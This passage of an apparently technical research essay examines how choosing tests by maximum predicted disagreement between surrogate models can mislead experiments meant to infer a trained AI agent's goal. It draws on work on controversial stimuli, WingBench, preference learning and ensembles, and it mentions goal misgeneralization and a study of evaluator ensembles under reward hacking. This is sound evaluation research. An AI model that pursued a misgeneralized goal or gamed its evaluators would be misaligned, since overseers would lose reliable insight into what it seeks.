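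In their main simulations, Sloman and colleagues drew random quadratic relationships and fitted a line, a quadratic and a cubic to 100 measurements each, repeating the experiment 1,000 times. They scored each fit on how well it predicted new observations from random points in the range. With the quadratic and cubic models, which can represent the true relationship, adaptive measurement reached the best achievable accuracy faster than random measurement. With the line, adaptive measurement gave worse predictions than random measurement. They call the shortfall active learning bias and measure it by how much the prediction loss exceeds that of the best-fitting model.

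The bias grew with the degree of misspecification, measured by how far the best-fitting line was from the truth. The best points for a linear model don't depend on the observed data, so every simulated experiment with the line used the same rule for choosing points, however curved the truth was. The same lopsided sample produced more bias when the line was a worse fit. Sloman and colleagues had expected the bias to grow because they reasoned that a more mistaken model would lead to worse choices of points, but that can't be the explanation in these simulations.

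The bias shrank when the model assumed noisier observations. Raising the assumed standard deviation from 100, the true value, to 1,000 made adaptive measurement about as accurate as random measurement in the long run. Sloman and colleagues then reran the simulations with the larger assumed noise but kept the measurement points chosen under the smaller value. The bias was again almost gone, so the improvement came almost entirely from the wider predictions, not from better measurement points.

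The same pattern appeared in simulated choices between gambles. The experimenter assumed that people follow expected utility theory, in which people weight each payoff by its probability. When the simulated people did so, adaptive questions worked faster than random ones and caused no bias. When they instead followed prospect theory, in which people misjudge probabilities and dislike losses more than they like equal gains, adaptive questions led to worse predictions than random ones. The bias again shrank when the experimenter assumed noisier choices. In a third set of simulations, with yes-or-no outcomes, that assumption reduced the bias but did not remove it.

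These experiments estimate the parameters of one model, and they succeed if the model predicts well over a known range of inputs. A goal experiment tries to work out which of two goals an agent has, and random tests are a poorer alternative there because many of them can't distinguish the goals at all. The results therefore don't show how large the error would be in a goal experiment, but they do show that a method can be efficient with the right model and worse than random choice with a wrong one.

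Assuming more noise helps here too, but only partly. If the experimenter changes the predictions from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.7 and 0.3, one move to the left gives odds of 2.3 to 1 instead of 19 to 1, and three moves give about 13 to 1 instead of 6,859 to 1. Sloman and colleagues warn that assuming more noise weakens the conclusions an experimenter can draw from limited data. If the original surrogates were right, the experimenter would need four moves to the left to reach the odds that one move should have given. Ten moves to the left at the bad test would still give almost 5,000 to 1, because the assumed noise is independent from run to run and surrogate error is not.

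Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, point out that a wrong model affects both the choice of data in an adaptive experiment and their interpretation. In a goal experiment, the experimenter interprets the agent's behavior at a test using the same surrogates that overstate the difference there. An experimenter who used the surrogates only to choose the maze, and had a better way to predict what agents with each goal would do in it, would still waste a run but wouldn't reach a false verdict.

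Tang and colleagues also split the prediction error into parts. Let f* be the truth, f̄ the best approximation that the model allows and f̂ the model fitted to the data. At any input,

(f̂ − f*)² = (f̄ − f*)² + (f̂ − f̄)² + 2(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄).

The first term comes from the model's limits and the second from fitting it to limited data. The last term is positive when these two errors have the same direction and negative when they have opposite directions, so the right data can partly offset a model's flaws. Tang and colleagues built a rule that selects data for this effect, as well as for informativeness and for how typical they are of the inputs that matter. In their experiments, models trained on data selected this way predicted better than models trained on data selected for informativeness, typicality or just those two together. A search for maximum predicted disagreement considers only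 informativeness.

### The case for unfamiliar tests

A serious argument for the opposite view, that unfamiliar inputs make the best tests, comes from research that uses neural networks as models of human vision. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, note that networks trained to label images accurately will mostly agree on ordinary images, even if they work in different ways. For example, a network might tell pets from wild animals by the type of camera used, since owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. Its labels would match people's even though people don't use that clue.

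They therefore synthesized images on which two models disagree, which they call controversial stimuli. The method is close to a search for the test with the largest predicted disagreement. To find an image that model A classifies as a 7 and model B as a 3, they maximized the score

min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)},

where p_A(7) is the probability that model A gives to the presence of a 7. The score takes the smallest of the four numbers, so it is high only if model A detects a 7 and no 3, while model B detects a 3 and no 7. If the numbers are 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the score is 0.8. The search began with random noise and adjusted the image step by step to raise the score, and a score of 0.75 counted as controversial enough. Golan and colleagues would have preferred expected information gain, but considered it too difficult to compute for complex networks without strong assumptions.

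They then asked people to rate how likely it was that each image contained each digit or type of object.

| | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | 9 | 7 |
| Synthetic images | 720 | 420 in each of two runs |
| Ordinary images | 100 | 60 |
| People | 30 | 60, with 30 in each run |
| Best model overall | Analysis by Synthesis | Joint Energy Model |

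Both winning models learn something about what images look like. Analysis by Synthesis has a separate network for each digit and picks the digit whose network best accounts for the image. The Joint Energy Model learns to label images and to estimate how typical they are. Most of the other models are discriminative, meaning they learn only to map images to labels.

When the search targeted images on which two ordinary discriminative models disagreed, it usually produced patterns that people found meaningless. One model confidently detected a 7 and the other a 3, while human judgments matched neither. Golan and colleagues count this as evidence against both models. A discriminative network still detected digits in such patterns even when it had also been trained on images without digits.

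They argue that a flexible network can match human answers on images like its training data, regardless of how it works inside. But to predict human answers to very different images, it has to generalize the way people do. Unfamiliar images are therefore a severe test, one that a wrong model is likely to fail.

Choosing images by disagreement was also efficient in a later experiment on how people judge the similarity of faces. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) compared six models. With random or systematically chosen pairs of faces, no model predicted human judgments significantly better than all the others. With controversial pairs, on which the models disagreed, one model beat the other five, and did so again with a second set of pairs.

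A model's ranking on unfamiliar images may not hold for familiar ones. Golan and colleagues found that discriminative models predicted human responses to ordinary handwritten digits better than Analysis by Synthesis did, and that a discriminative network did best for ordinary photographs. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) compared types of images by how well they help researchers identify a target network. Realistic images worked better than textures and noise for every target, and they did not have to match the training data exactly. The textures and noise images were not optimized for disagreement, so this result does not contradict Golan and colleagues, but it does show that unfamiliarity alone does not make an image a good test.

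### When the model is the hypothesis

In the vision experiments of Golan and colleagues, unlike in goal experiments, each network is itself a hypothesis about human vision, and its output is exactly what the hypothesis predicts. If the network detects a 7 where people see only a meaningless pattern, the hypothesis is wrong about people, however strange the pattern is. There is no surrogate error because the network does not stand in for anything else, so a search that finds a network's worst mistakes does what the researchers want.

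A goal surrogate only approximates its hypothesis. "The agent seeks the coin" is true of many networks, which may differ in how they handle dead ends, closed doors or unfamiliar colors. The surrogate is at best one of these networks, so if it goes left in an odd maze and the real agent goes right, the real agent may still be seeking the coin.

When human judgments matched neither discriminative network, Golan and colleagues learned that both networks were poor models of vision. But an experimenter who finds that an agent's behavior matches neither surrogate learns only that both surrogates are wrong about that maze, and may learn nothing about the agent's goal. A controversial image is guaranteed to count against at least one of the two models, since people can't agree with both. A controversial maze is likewise guaranteed to count against at least one surrogate, but it may not count against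 either possible goal.

Vision researchers run into this problem when they draw conclusions about a whole type of network. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) argue in their commentary *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis* that experiments can refute particular networks but not neural networks in general, which can carry out any computation. They call the differences between current networks and human vision "bugs" of particular models. A goal is a narrower hypothesis than "some neural network" because it rules out some behavior, but many networks still fit it.

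Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte also acknowledge that their experiments were limited by using a single trained copy of each model. *Individual differences among deep neural network models* found that networks trained in the same way from different random starting points represented images differently. The differences were about as large as those caused by training on different kinds of images. So testing a claim about even one design and one training method requires more than one network.

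### Deciding what a failed prediction counts against

In philosophy, the Duhem-Quine problem is the difficulty of identifying what was wrong when a prediction fails. A hypothesis usually yields predictions only when combined with other assumptions, so either the hypothesis or an assumption could be wrong. *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem* (2004) considers how much a failure should lower confidence in each. Here, the hypothesis is that the agent has a particular goal, and the other assumption is that the surrogate is accurate at the selected test.

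A calculation shows how much the conclusion depends on prior trust in the surrogate. Suppose the prior probability that the agent seeks the coin is 50 percent, the coin surrogate goes right with probability 0.05, and the agent goes right. Assume an agent would go right half the time if it had another goal, or if it sought the coin but the surrogate were wrong about this maze.

| Trust in the surrogate before the test | Probability of the coin goal afterwards | Trust in the surrogate afterwards |
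|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13% | 91% |
| 30% | 42% | 19% |

The failed prediction counts mostly against the coin goal when the surrogate is trusted. When the surrogate is doubtful, the goal's probability falls by only 8 percentage points, even though the prediction and the agent's behavior are the same in both rows. Searches for the largest predicted disagreement favor unfamiliar states, where a doubtful surrogate, as in the lower row, is more realistic.

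The experimenter still has to justify the figure of 95 or 30 percent. *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) criticizes the standard Bayesian solution for begging the question against people who think nobody can assign the blame for a failed prediction. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) replies to a similar worry about falsification by arguing that scientists can also test the auxiliary assumptions and use the results to decide how to respond to a failure. For a surrogate, this means checking its accuracy near the selected test with evidence that does not depend on already knowing the agent's goal.

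### When the severe-test argument carries over

Mayo gives a minimal requirement for evidence in the blog post *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*. Data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had practically no chance of finding the claim's flaws. In the false verdict above, the claim is that the agent seeks the coin. If the agent instead sought the right end, it would still go left 90 percent of the time and appear to confirm the claim, although the surrogates' estimate of that chance was 5 percent. A test of a goal is severe only if the true disagreement is large, and predicted disagreement is at best an estimate of it.

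Mayo discusses an experiment that illustrates a severe test. People and networks learned to sort objects whose category depended on how the parts were arranged, such as which part was on top. When researchers kept the parts and changed the arrangement, people changed their answers and the networks did not. The researchers didn't need a second network to make a prediction, because the claim that people and networks use the same features already implies that they would respond alike.

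Some goals have consequences that don't depend on the details of a surrogate. An agent that seeks the coin should take it when it sees the coin one step away and can reach it safely. The permeable wall in the CoinRun experiments provided a similar test, since an agent whose goal was to reach the wall had no reason to continue past it. Such tests still assume that the agent perceives the situation correctly and can act on its goal, but an experimenter can check those assumptions more easily than the exact probabilities that a trained surrogate gives in a strange maze.

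The argument also applies when the experimenter is asking about the surrogate's training process. Suppose the hypothesis is that the agent behaves like networks trained with a certain reward on certain levels. New networks trained that way are examples of what the hypothesis describes, so if the agent behaves unlike all of them in a maze, even an unfamiliar one, the result counts against the hypothesis. The experimenter learns something about how the agent generalizes, but this conclusion is narrower than one about the agent's goal, because an agent with a different training history could seek the same coin.

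## How large is the effect where it has been measured?

To measure the effect directly, a researcher would need agents with known goals, some trained to seek the coin and others to seek the right end. The researcher would train the surrogates in separate runs, search for the tests with the largest predicted disagreement, and compare predicted with true disagreement on those tests and on random ones. A limited literature search found no study that does this, either for goals or for rewards inferred from a trained agent's behavior. Arghal and colleagues knew their agent's goal because they assigned it, but they set out to evaluate how well the agent pursued it and to find representations of it inside the network.

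The nearest measurements come from aircraft design, from learning human preferences and from picking levels to train on.

### Searching for wings with a learned predictor

In *WingBench*, published in November 2026, the search has the same structure as a search for tests. A fast learned model scores thousands of candidates, and the best go on to a much slower trial. Each candidate is an aircraft wing whose shape is defined by 38 numbers. Its score is its lift-to-drag ratio, averaged over three flight speeds. The task has three versions, which require low, nominal or high lift. A predictor called AeroTransformer estimates the score in about a second. A fluid-dynamics simulation, treated as the truth, takes about 30 processor-core hours. Each run allowed up to 4,096 predictions and 32 simulations.

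The search could choose any wing within 3.5 standard deviations of the average on each of the 38 numbers. This range covers 93 percent of the wings in the source data but also allows many wings unlike any in that data.

Of 6,629 requested simulations, 4,009 (60 percent) returned no score. In 2,730 of these, the software failed to build a usable mesh, the grid of cells around the wing on which the simulation runs. Nearly all the others ran out of time or stopped with an error. In the source data, only about 7 percent of the attempted wings had no valid result, but that was by a looser standard, because a wing in *WingBench* needs valid results at all three speeds.

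A failed simulation does not prove that a wing is impossible. When the researchers retried 1,913 failed wings using a mesh with more layers, 605 passed the mesh stage. But the failures were not just random, since repeated simulations of the same wing agreed on success or failure in 800 of 809 cases.

The share of simulations that returned a score depended on how the search used the predictor and the earlier results.

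| Search method | Low lift | Nominal lift | High lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulate the predictor's 32 favorites | 0% | 26% | 37% |
| Use earlier results to pick from a fixed list of 64 favorites | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| Use earlier results to redirect the search | 4% | 77% | 77% |
| Search without the predictor | 36% | 28% | 15% |

Simulating the wing designs that the predictor rated highest is equivalent to running the tests with the largest predicted disagreement. At low lift, none of those 320 simulations returned a score, while more than a third did in the search without the predictor. The predictor did help when simulations succeeded. At nominal lift, among runs that found a working wing, the best of its top-rated designs had an average ratio of about 33, compared with 17 without the predictor. The harm came mainly from failed simulations, which the predictor could not learn about because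 its training data contained only completed ones.

### Failed simulations and wrong predictions

An appendix to *WingBench* attributes the predictor's overly optimistic scores to the optimizer's curse and points out that selection acts on failures as well as on errors. The predictor scores every wing, including those that the simulation can't handle. The ranking therefore doesn't penalize a wing that will fail in the simulation, and the search keeps it if its predicted score is high.

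The error in the predicted score is a separate matter, and there is less evidence about its size. The researchers describe several runs in which AI agents chose the wings, including these.

| Wing | Predicted ratio | Simulated ratio | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low lift, second wing in the run | 18.30 | 16.04 | 14% |
| Low lift, third wing | 19.08 | 15.74 | 21% |
| Nominal lift, first wing | 32.76 | 32.06 | 2% |
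| Nominal lift, second wing | 35.70 | 33.15 | 8% |
| High lift, fourth wing | 24.85 | 24.89 | none |

In both the low-lift and nominal-lift runs, the wing with the higher predicted ratio had the larger overestimate. At low lift, the third wing had a higher predicted ratio than the second but a lower ratio in simulation. The researchers picked these cases to illustrate the agents' decisions, so the table shows that errors of 10 to 20 percent occur but not how common they are. In another run, the predictor stayed within 0.5 percent of the simulation for three wings in a row.

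The researchers also tested whether a classifier could identify failing wings in advance. They measured its accuracy by AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failing wing gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Suppose three failing wings have risk scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two successful wings have 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a failing wing with a successful one, and the failing wing has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

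Three standard types of classifier, trained on records of 4,544 source wings, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.71 on source wings held back from training. When they were trained on the central 85 percent of wings and tested on the most extreme 15 percent, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.63. On 3,840 wings that the predictor-guided searches had proposed, it ranged from 0.41 to 0.75, depending on the classifier and the task. At low lift, no classifier did noticeably better than guessing, and one did worse. At the other two lift levels, the best AUC was higher than any on the source data, so the classifiers did not fail at every level.

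An experimenter who trains a detector for states where the surrogates are unreliable could face a similar problem. The detector's accuracy on ordinary states would be a poor guide to its accuracy on the states that the search selects.

In *WingBench*, a failed simulation resembles a wasted test, because the user can see that something went wrong. Nothing in *WingBench* corresponds to a false verdict, because a completed simulation replaces the predicted score with the true one. By contrast, an experimenter who runs a goal test sees what the agent does but never sees the true disagreement between the agent's possible goals.

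### Questions chosen by disagreement

Researchers who train agents on human preferences have compared selecting tests by predicted disagreement with selecting them at random. In each test, a person watches two short clips of behavior and picks the better one. Several reward models, each a guess about what the person wants, serve as the surrogates. They predict the person's choice, and the search selects the pairs of clips on which they disagree most. These studies measure how well the resulting agent performs, so they show whether selecting by disagreement helped on balance but not how much it inflated the predicted disagreement.

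Early results were mixed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used disagreement among three reward models to choose which pairs to show a person, drawing ten candidates for each pair shown. For comparison, they repeated the training on robotics tasks and Atari games with randomly chosen pairs and simulated answers. Selection by disagreement impaired performance in some tasks. They call their measure of uncertainty crude and would have preferred to choose questions by the expected value of the answer.

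Selection failed more broadly in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about photographs. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight methods for choosing which examples to label, using five models and four datasets. The methods did little or no better than random choice, and some did worse. One of the eight used expected information gain, a score that is supposed to ignore noise.

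Karamcheti and colleagues traced the failure to questions that the models could not learn to answer. Some required reading text in the photograph, some required outside knowledge, and some had several correct answers. Such questions made up 25 to 30 percent of the standard dataset, VQA-2. The models remained uncertain about them, so the selection methods selected many of them early on and moved to easier questions only as they became scarce. Random selection included them only in proportion to their share of the dataset.

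Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) got better results from choosing questions by disagreement in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They drew all their clips from recordings of earlier behavior and mostly used simulated answers based on the true reward. Averaged over three training runs, agents did better in 14 of 16 tasks when the questions were chosen by an ensemble's disagreement than when they were chosen at random. But in most of these tasks, agents did fairly well even with a constant reward, so the choice of questions could not matter much. The researchers singled out five tasks in which the reward did matter. In the scores below, 0 is the performance of a random policy and 100 is the performance with the true reward.

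| Task | Random questions | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78 | 94 |
| Medium maze | 72 | 86 |
| Running robot | 96 | 114 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 80 | 105 |
| Merging traffic | 110 | 89 |

The paper reports that questions chosen for disagreement beat random questions in all five tasks, but by its own figures they did worse in merging traffic. The gains in the other four tasks are substantial, although with only three runs per task, chance could have had a large effect on the results.

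In the more recent *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit. They trained a simulated running robot on answers from two teachers with conflicting preferences. For each question, they drew ten candidate pairs of clips and asked about the pair whose answer was most uncertain. Over five training runs, this method stayed slightly ahead of uniform sampling. Clip length mattered more than which clips were chosen, and they kept uniform sampling as their default.

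### Scores for choosing training levels

A similar search can pick an agent's training levels. Many methods look for levels with high regret, the difference between the best achievable return and the agent's own. Computing regret requires the best policy for every level, which is rarely available, so these methods use stand-in scores.

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked the two most common scores in a simulated robot-navigation task. Both rely on the agent's estimates of its expected return. One score averages the amounts by which outcomes exceeded those estimates, and the other compares the estimates with the best return the agent has achieved on the level.

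They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1, and compared each score with how much the agent could still learn from the level, measured by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This measure peaks at 0.25 when the agent solves a level half the time and is zero when the agent always or never solves it. The score based on the best return did not correlate with this measure, and the other score correlated only weakly. The score based on the best return also rose slightly with the success rate, although regret on a solvable level falls as the agent succeeds more often.

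As a result, two standard methods did much of their training on levels the agent had already mastered. The agent's success rate on the levels they chose averaged between 84 and 97 percent, and p(1 − p) averaged only 0.01 to 0.02. Randomly drawn levels, measured with a different agent, averaged 0.01. Rutherford and colleagues instead ran the agent on thousands of random levels and kept those with the highest measured p(1 − p). These averaged 0.22, and training on them produced more robust agents.

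These scores were poor guides over the whole range of levels, not just at the top of the ranking, so this problem differs from the optimizer's curse. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent's estimates are bad because it sees so little of its surroundings. An experimenter should therefore check whether predicted disagreement tracks true disagreement at all before worrying about the extremes.

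To measure robustness, the researchers ran each agent ten times on each of 10,000 solvable levels and selected the levels where it did worst. Some of those results were bad luck, so they ran the agent again on the selected levels and reported only the new results. This removes the selection bias because luck varies from run to run. Rerunning would not remove a surrogate's error, which stays the same each time.

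### When selection helped

The quality of the uncertainty estimate can determine whether selection helps at all. Besides ensembles, Shin and colleagues tried dropout, which gets varying predictions from a single network by randomly switching off some of its units. They tested each method with two scores, disagreement and expected information gain, on the same tasks and recordings. The counts below divide the 16 tasks by whether selection beat random questions.

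| Uncertainty estimate and score | Better than random | Equal | Worse than random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, disagreement | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Ensemble, information gain | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Dropout, disagreement | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Dropout, information gain | 6 | 0 | 10 |

Some of these differences are tiny, but selection usually helped with the ensemble and usually hurt with dropout. Expected information gain did not make up for the poorer estimate, and it did not help in visual question answering either.

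Even an accurate score can fail if the pool contains the wrong candidates. Rutherford and colleagues also trained agents on the levels with the highest measured failure rate. When the pool contained only solvable levels, where the failure rate closely matches regret, this worked as well as their own method. When they allowed any level, the same score worked poorly because it favored levels that no agent could solve.

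Karamcheti and colleagues found the same effect in reverse when they removed half the pool, mostly questions that the models could not learn. The selection methods then needed only a half to a third as many examples as random choice. Removing less of the pool brought a smaller improvement. But they identified the bad questions by training on the whole labeled pool, which someone who is still deciding what to label can't do. An experimenter would similarly struggle to find the mazes where the surrogates are wrong, though checking whether a maze has a reachable coin is easy.

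Restricting the search to familiar material is not enough by itself. In visual question answering, all the questions came from existing datasets, and selection still failed. Selection seems to help when the result of a trial can correct the model that chose it. A person's answer shows which of the reward models was wrong, so a question chosen because of a model's error can still be useful. Answers to the unlearnable questions could not correct the models in this way, because the models could not use them. In the wing searches, results helped much more when they could redirect the search than when they could only reorder a fixed list.

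For this reason, the gains from preference learning probably overstate what an experimenter can expect from selecting goal tests. The experimenter cannot tell from the agent's behavior in a maze which surrogate was wrong, because the agent's goal is unknown. An experimenter who retrained the coin surrogate to match that behavior would be assuming that the agent seeks the coin.

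## Does training several surrogates for each goal solve the problem?

An experimenter with one surrogate per goal can't tell whether a large predicted gap comes from the goals or from the surrogates. Training several surrogates for each goal helps, because disagreement among surrogates for the same goal is a sign that their predictions are unreliable. This addresses errors specific to one surrogate, but not errors they all share.

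Training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce agents with different preferences. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, changing only the seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. When each agent then had to choose between a green line and a yellow gem, many preferred the line and others the gem. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels of an image, and the researchers think that agents relying on the green channel went for the line while those relying on the red channel went for the gem. An experimenter who trained only one surrogate for "reach the line" would get one of these two kinds of agent at random.

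### The procedure

1. Train m surrogates for each candidate goal, with different random seeds, training levels or network designs. Together they form the goal's ensemble.
2. At each possible test, compute what every surrogate predicts.
3. Average the predictions for each goal and take the gap between the averages.
4. Measure how much the surrogates for the same goal differ from one another.
5. Run the test where the disagreement between goals is largest relative to the disagreement within each goal.

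For two goals, let q̄_A and q̄_B be the average predictions for "goes left", and s_A and s_B the standard deviations within each ensemble. The score in step 5 is

|q̄_A − q̄_B| ÷ √(s_A² + s_B²).

Suppose three surrogates for each goal give these probabilities of going left.

| | Surrogates for goal A | Surrogates for goal B |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.98, 0.55, 0.10 | 0.05, 0.60, 0.45 |
| State 2 | 0.85, 0.80, 0.82 | 0.20, 0.25, 0.15 |
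| State 3 | 0.40, 0.99, 0.98 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.03 |

With only the first surrogate for each goal, the experimenter would choose state 1. But the other two pairs of surrogates predict that an agent with goal B would go left more often there, so the first pair produced the large gap by chance. The next table compares several scores. The pessimistic gap is the gap between averages minus a multiple (here 1) of the spread √(s_A² + s_B²). The information score is the expected information gain, computed from the average predictions.

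| Score | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, first pair only | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Gap between averages | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Pessimistic gap | −0.35 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Information score | 0.02 bits | 0.30 bits | 0.45 bits |
| Gap divided by spread | 0.3 | 11 | 2.1 |

Every score that uses the whole ensemble ranks state 1 last, but the scores differ on whether state 2 or state 3 comes first. In state 3, two surrogates for goal A predict with near certainty that the agent goes left, and the third predicts the opposite with less confidence. The gap between averages and the information score rank state 3 first because the two confident predictions outweigh the third. The pessimistic gap and the ratio rank state 2 first. A later section covers a fuller Bayesian treatment of this uncertainty.

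The ratio can also favor a test that barely distinguishes the goals. If the surrogates predict about 0.12 for one goal and 0.10 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.001 in each ensemble, the ratio is 14, which is higher than the ratio for state 2. The experimenter can prevent this by requiring a minimum gap between the predictions or by adding a constant to the denominator.

A small ensemble also gives a noisy estimate of the spread, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out for networks that replace engineering simulations. If predictions vary independently and normally, the estimated spread will be less than a fifth of the true standard deviation about 4 percent of the time with three surrogates and about 0.3 percent of the time with five. A search for small spreads among thousands of tests will find these underestimates, so the optimizer's curse applies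 to the spread as well.

### Does pessimism beat a plain average?

*Learning-Augmented Optimization for Strategic Two-Echelon Spare Parts Network Design* (2026) searches for good warehouse networks by ranking each design by a low quantile of the ensemble's predictions. This pessimistic score is meant to offset the optimizer's curse.

In tests with language models, pessimistic scores have done little better than the plain average. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, had five AI judges pick the best of 32 answers to each of 120 math problems. The answer with the highest average score was correct 10 percent of the time. When they used the lowest of the five scores or subtracted a penalty for disagreement, the figure was 10.8 percent, a difference well within chance. Using five judges instead of one raised the share of correct choices by about 3 percentage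 points and reduced the overestimate of the chosen answer. The experiment had little power to distinguish the rules because the model that wrote the answers was right only 3 percent of the time.

### Errors that averaging can't remove

Let each surrogate's error have variance σ², and let the errors of any two surrogates for the same goal have correlation ρ. The sum of m errors has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average error:

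σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m).

Training more surrogates shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. The table shows the remaining standard deviation as a percentage of the standard deviation for a single surrogate.

| Correlation | 3 surrogates | 5 surrogates | 20 surrogates | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 45% | 22% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 71% | 63% | 54% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 77% | 72% | 71% |
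| 0.9 | 97% | 96% | 95% | 95% |

An ensemble of m surrogates whose errors have correlation ρ is equivalent to m ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, this is always less than two, so adding surrogates cannot reduce the standard deviation of the error below 71 percent of a single surrogate's. Five surrogates already give most of the possible reduction.

Correlations of this size occur in practice. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language models used as judges, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5 percent of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one. Afrin and Shihab measured an effective size of about 1.5 for a panel of four judges. No comparable figure exists for surrogates trained on a goal.

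In the earlier example of 1,000 states, a search with one surrogate per goal selected one of the ten unfamiliar states nearly 80 percent of the time. Averaging five surrogates per goal reduces this to about 25 percent if their errors are independent, but only to 63 percent if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of surrogates would reduce it only to 56 percent.

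Afrin and Shihab's bound on the winner's expected overestimate, like the bound described earlier, is proportional to the error's standard deviation and to the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidate tests. If the surrogates' errors have a correlation of 0.5, an unlimited ensemble halves the error's variance, which lowers the bound exactly as much as searching a thousand tests instead of a million.

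Errors common to the surrogates for both goals cancel in the gap, as explained earlier, and averaging reduces errors peculiar to one surrogate. Neither removes errors shared by the surrogates for one goal but absent from those for the other. Suppose every coin surrogate learned to look for yellow because all the training coins were yellow. In a maze with a yellow lamp on the left, the coin surrogates all go left and the right-end surrogates go right. If a real coin-seeker recognizes coins by their shape, it will ignore the lamp, so the large predicted gap will be wrong even though the surrogates for each goal agree with one another.

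*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit for reward models that score a language model's answers. As an ensemble of reward models grows, a language model trained on its average score approaches the one that training on the reward models' shared average would produce. If that shared average is biased, the resulting language model will be biased too.

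### When the spread gives a warning

Even if averaging can't correct the error in an unfamiliar state, the spread among surrogates for the same goal may reveal that the state is unfamiliar. In the example with 1,000 states, these surrogates differ ten times as much in unfamiliar states as in familiar ones, whether the correlation is 0 or 0.5. A score that penalizes spread would therefore avoid nearly all of the ten bad states. This works only if the correlation is about the same in both kinds of state. If surrogates agree more in unfamiliar states while their errors grow, the penalty makes the search favor the wrong tests.

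The predictions alone cannot rule out an error that all the surrogates share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by showing that if you add any amount to the true value and subtract the same amount from every model's error, all the predictions stay the same. For example, five coin surrogates could all predict 0.9 for "goes left" whether real coin-seekers go left 90 percent of the time or half the time.

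Shared error also reduces the spread among the surrogates' predictions, which makes their average look more accurate than it is. The average squared spread is proportional to 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the surrogates' errors. With five surrogates, an experimenter who relies on the spread and treats the errors as independent would understate the error of the average by a factor of about 2.4 at a correlation of 0.5, and almost 7 at 0.9.

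Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, found a case where disagreement fell as error rose. They trained three networks to predict how a simulated robot moves a block by pushing it. All three used the same fixed image encoder, network design and pool of training data. When they made the floor slippery, so that the block slid on instead of stopping, the error in the predicted position rose to 2.79 times its normal size, while disagreement between the networks fell to 0.77 times its normal level. An alarm set to go off in 5 percent of normal runs went off in only 2 percent of slippery ones. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the block's movement, raised disagreement by 13 percent, more than any change in friction did.

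To find out why, Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier frames in each network's input with copies of the current one. This removed all visible motion but barely changed the size of the errors. The networks had never learned to use the block's motion, which shows whether the floor is slippery. In training, the block moved only while the robot pushed it, so the current image and the robot's action were nearly enough to predict what came next. The researchers argue that an ensemble with more varied starting points wouldn't help, because the networks' predictions won't differ if they all ignore the same evidence.

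Their networks were trained for about 5 percent as many steps as the published model they copied, and they studied only one task. However, the published model also ignored the block's motion. For goal surrogates, the same problem could arise with anything that stayed constant in training. If every coin was yellow, nothing in training would push a coin surrogate to learn the difference between a coin and a yellow lamp, whatever its random seed.

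Ensembles do better when the unfamiliarity is visible in the input. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained networks to label photographs of animals and vehicles, then showed them pictures of house numbers. Disagreement between separately trained networks rose from 0.037 to 0.277 on a standard measure of divergence. In familiar conditions, disagreement can also indicate which predictions are poor. In Khan and Šiljak's experiment on the normal floor, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.56 for predictions one step ahead. It fell to 0.22 within 15 steps when the networks had to build on their own predictions, as a surrogate does when it simulates a whole route step by step.

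An ensemble's disagreement may not exceed a threshold set from training data, even when it is meant to. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) trained an ensemble of policies to imitate an expert, then penalized a new policy wherever the ensemble's variance exceeded a threshold based on the expert's data. For one type of policy, the variance often stayed below the threshold, so the new policy earned a positive reward almost everywhere.

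### What happened with reward models

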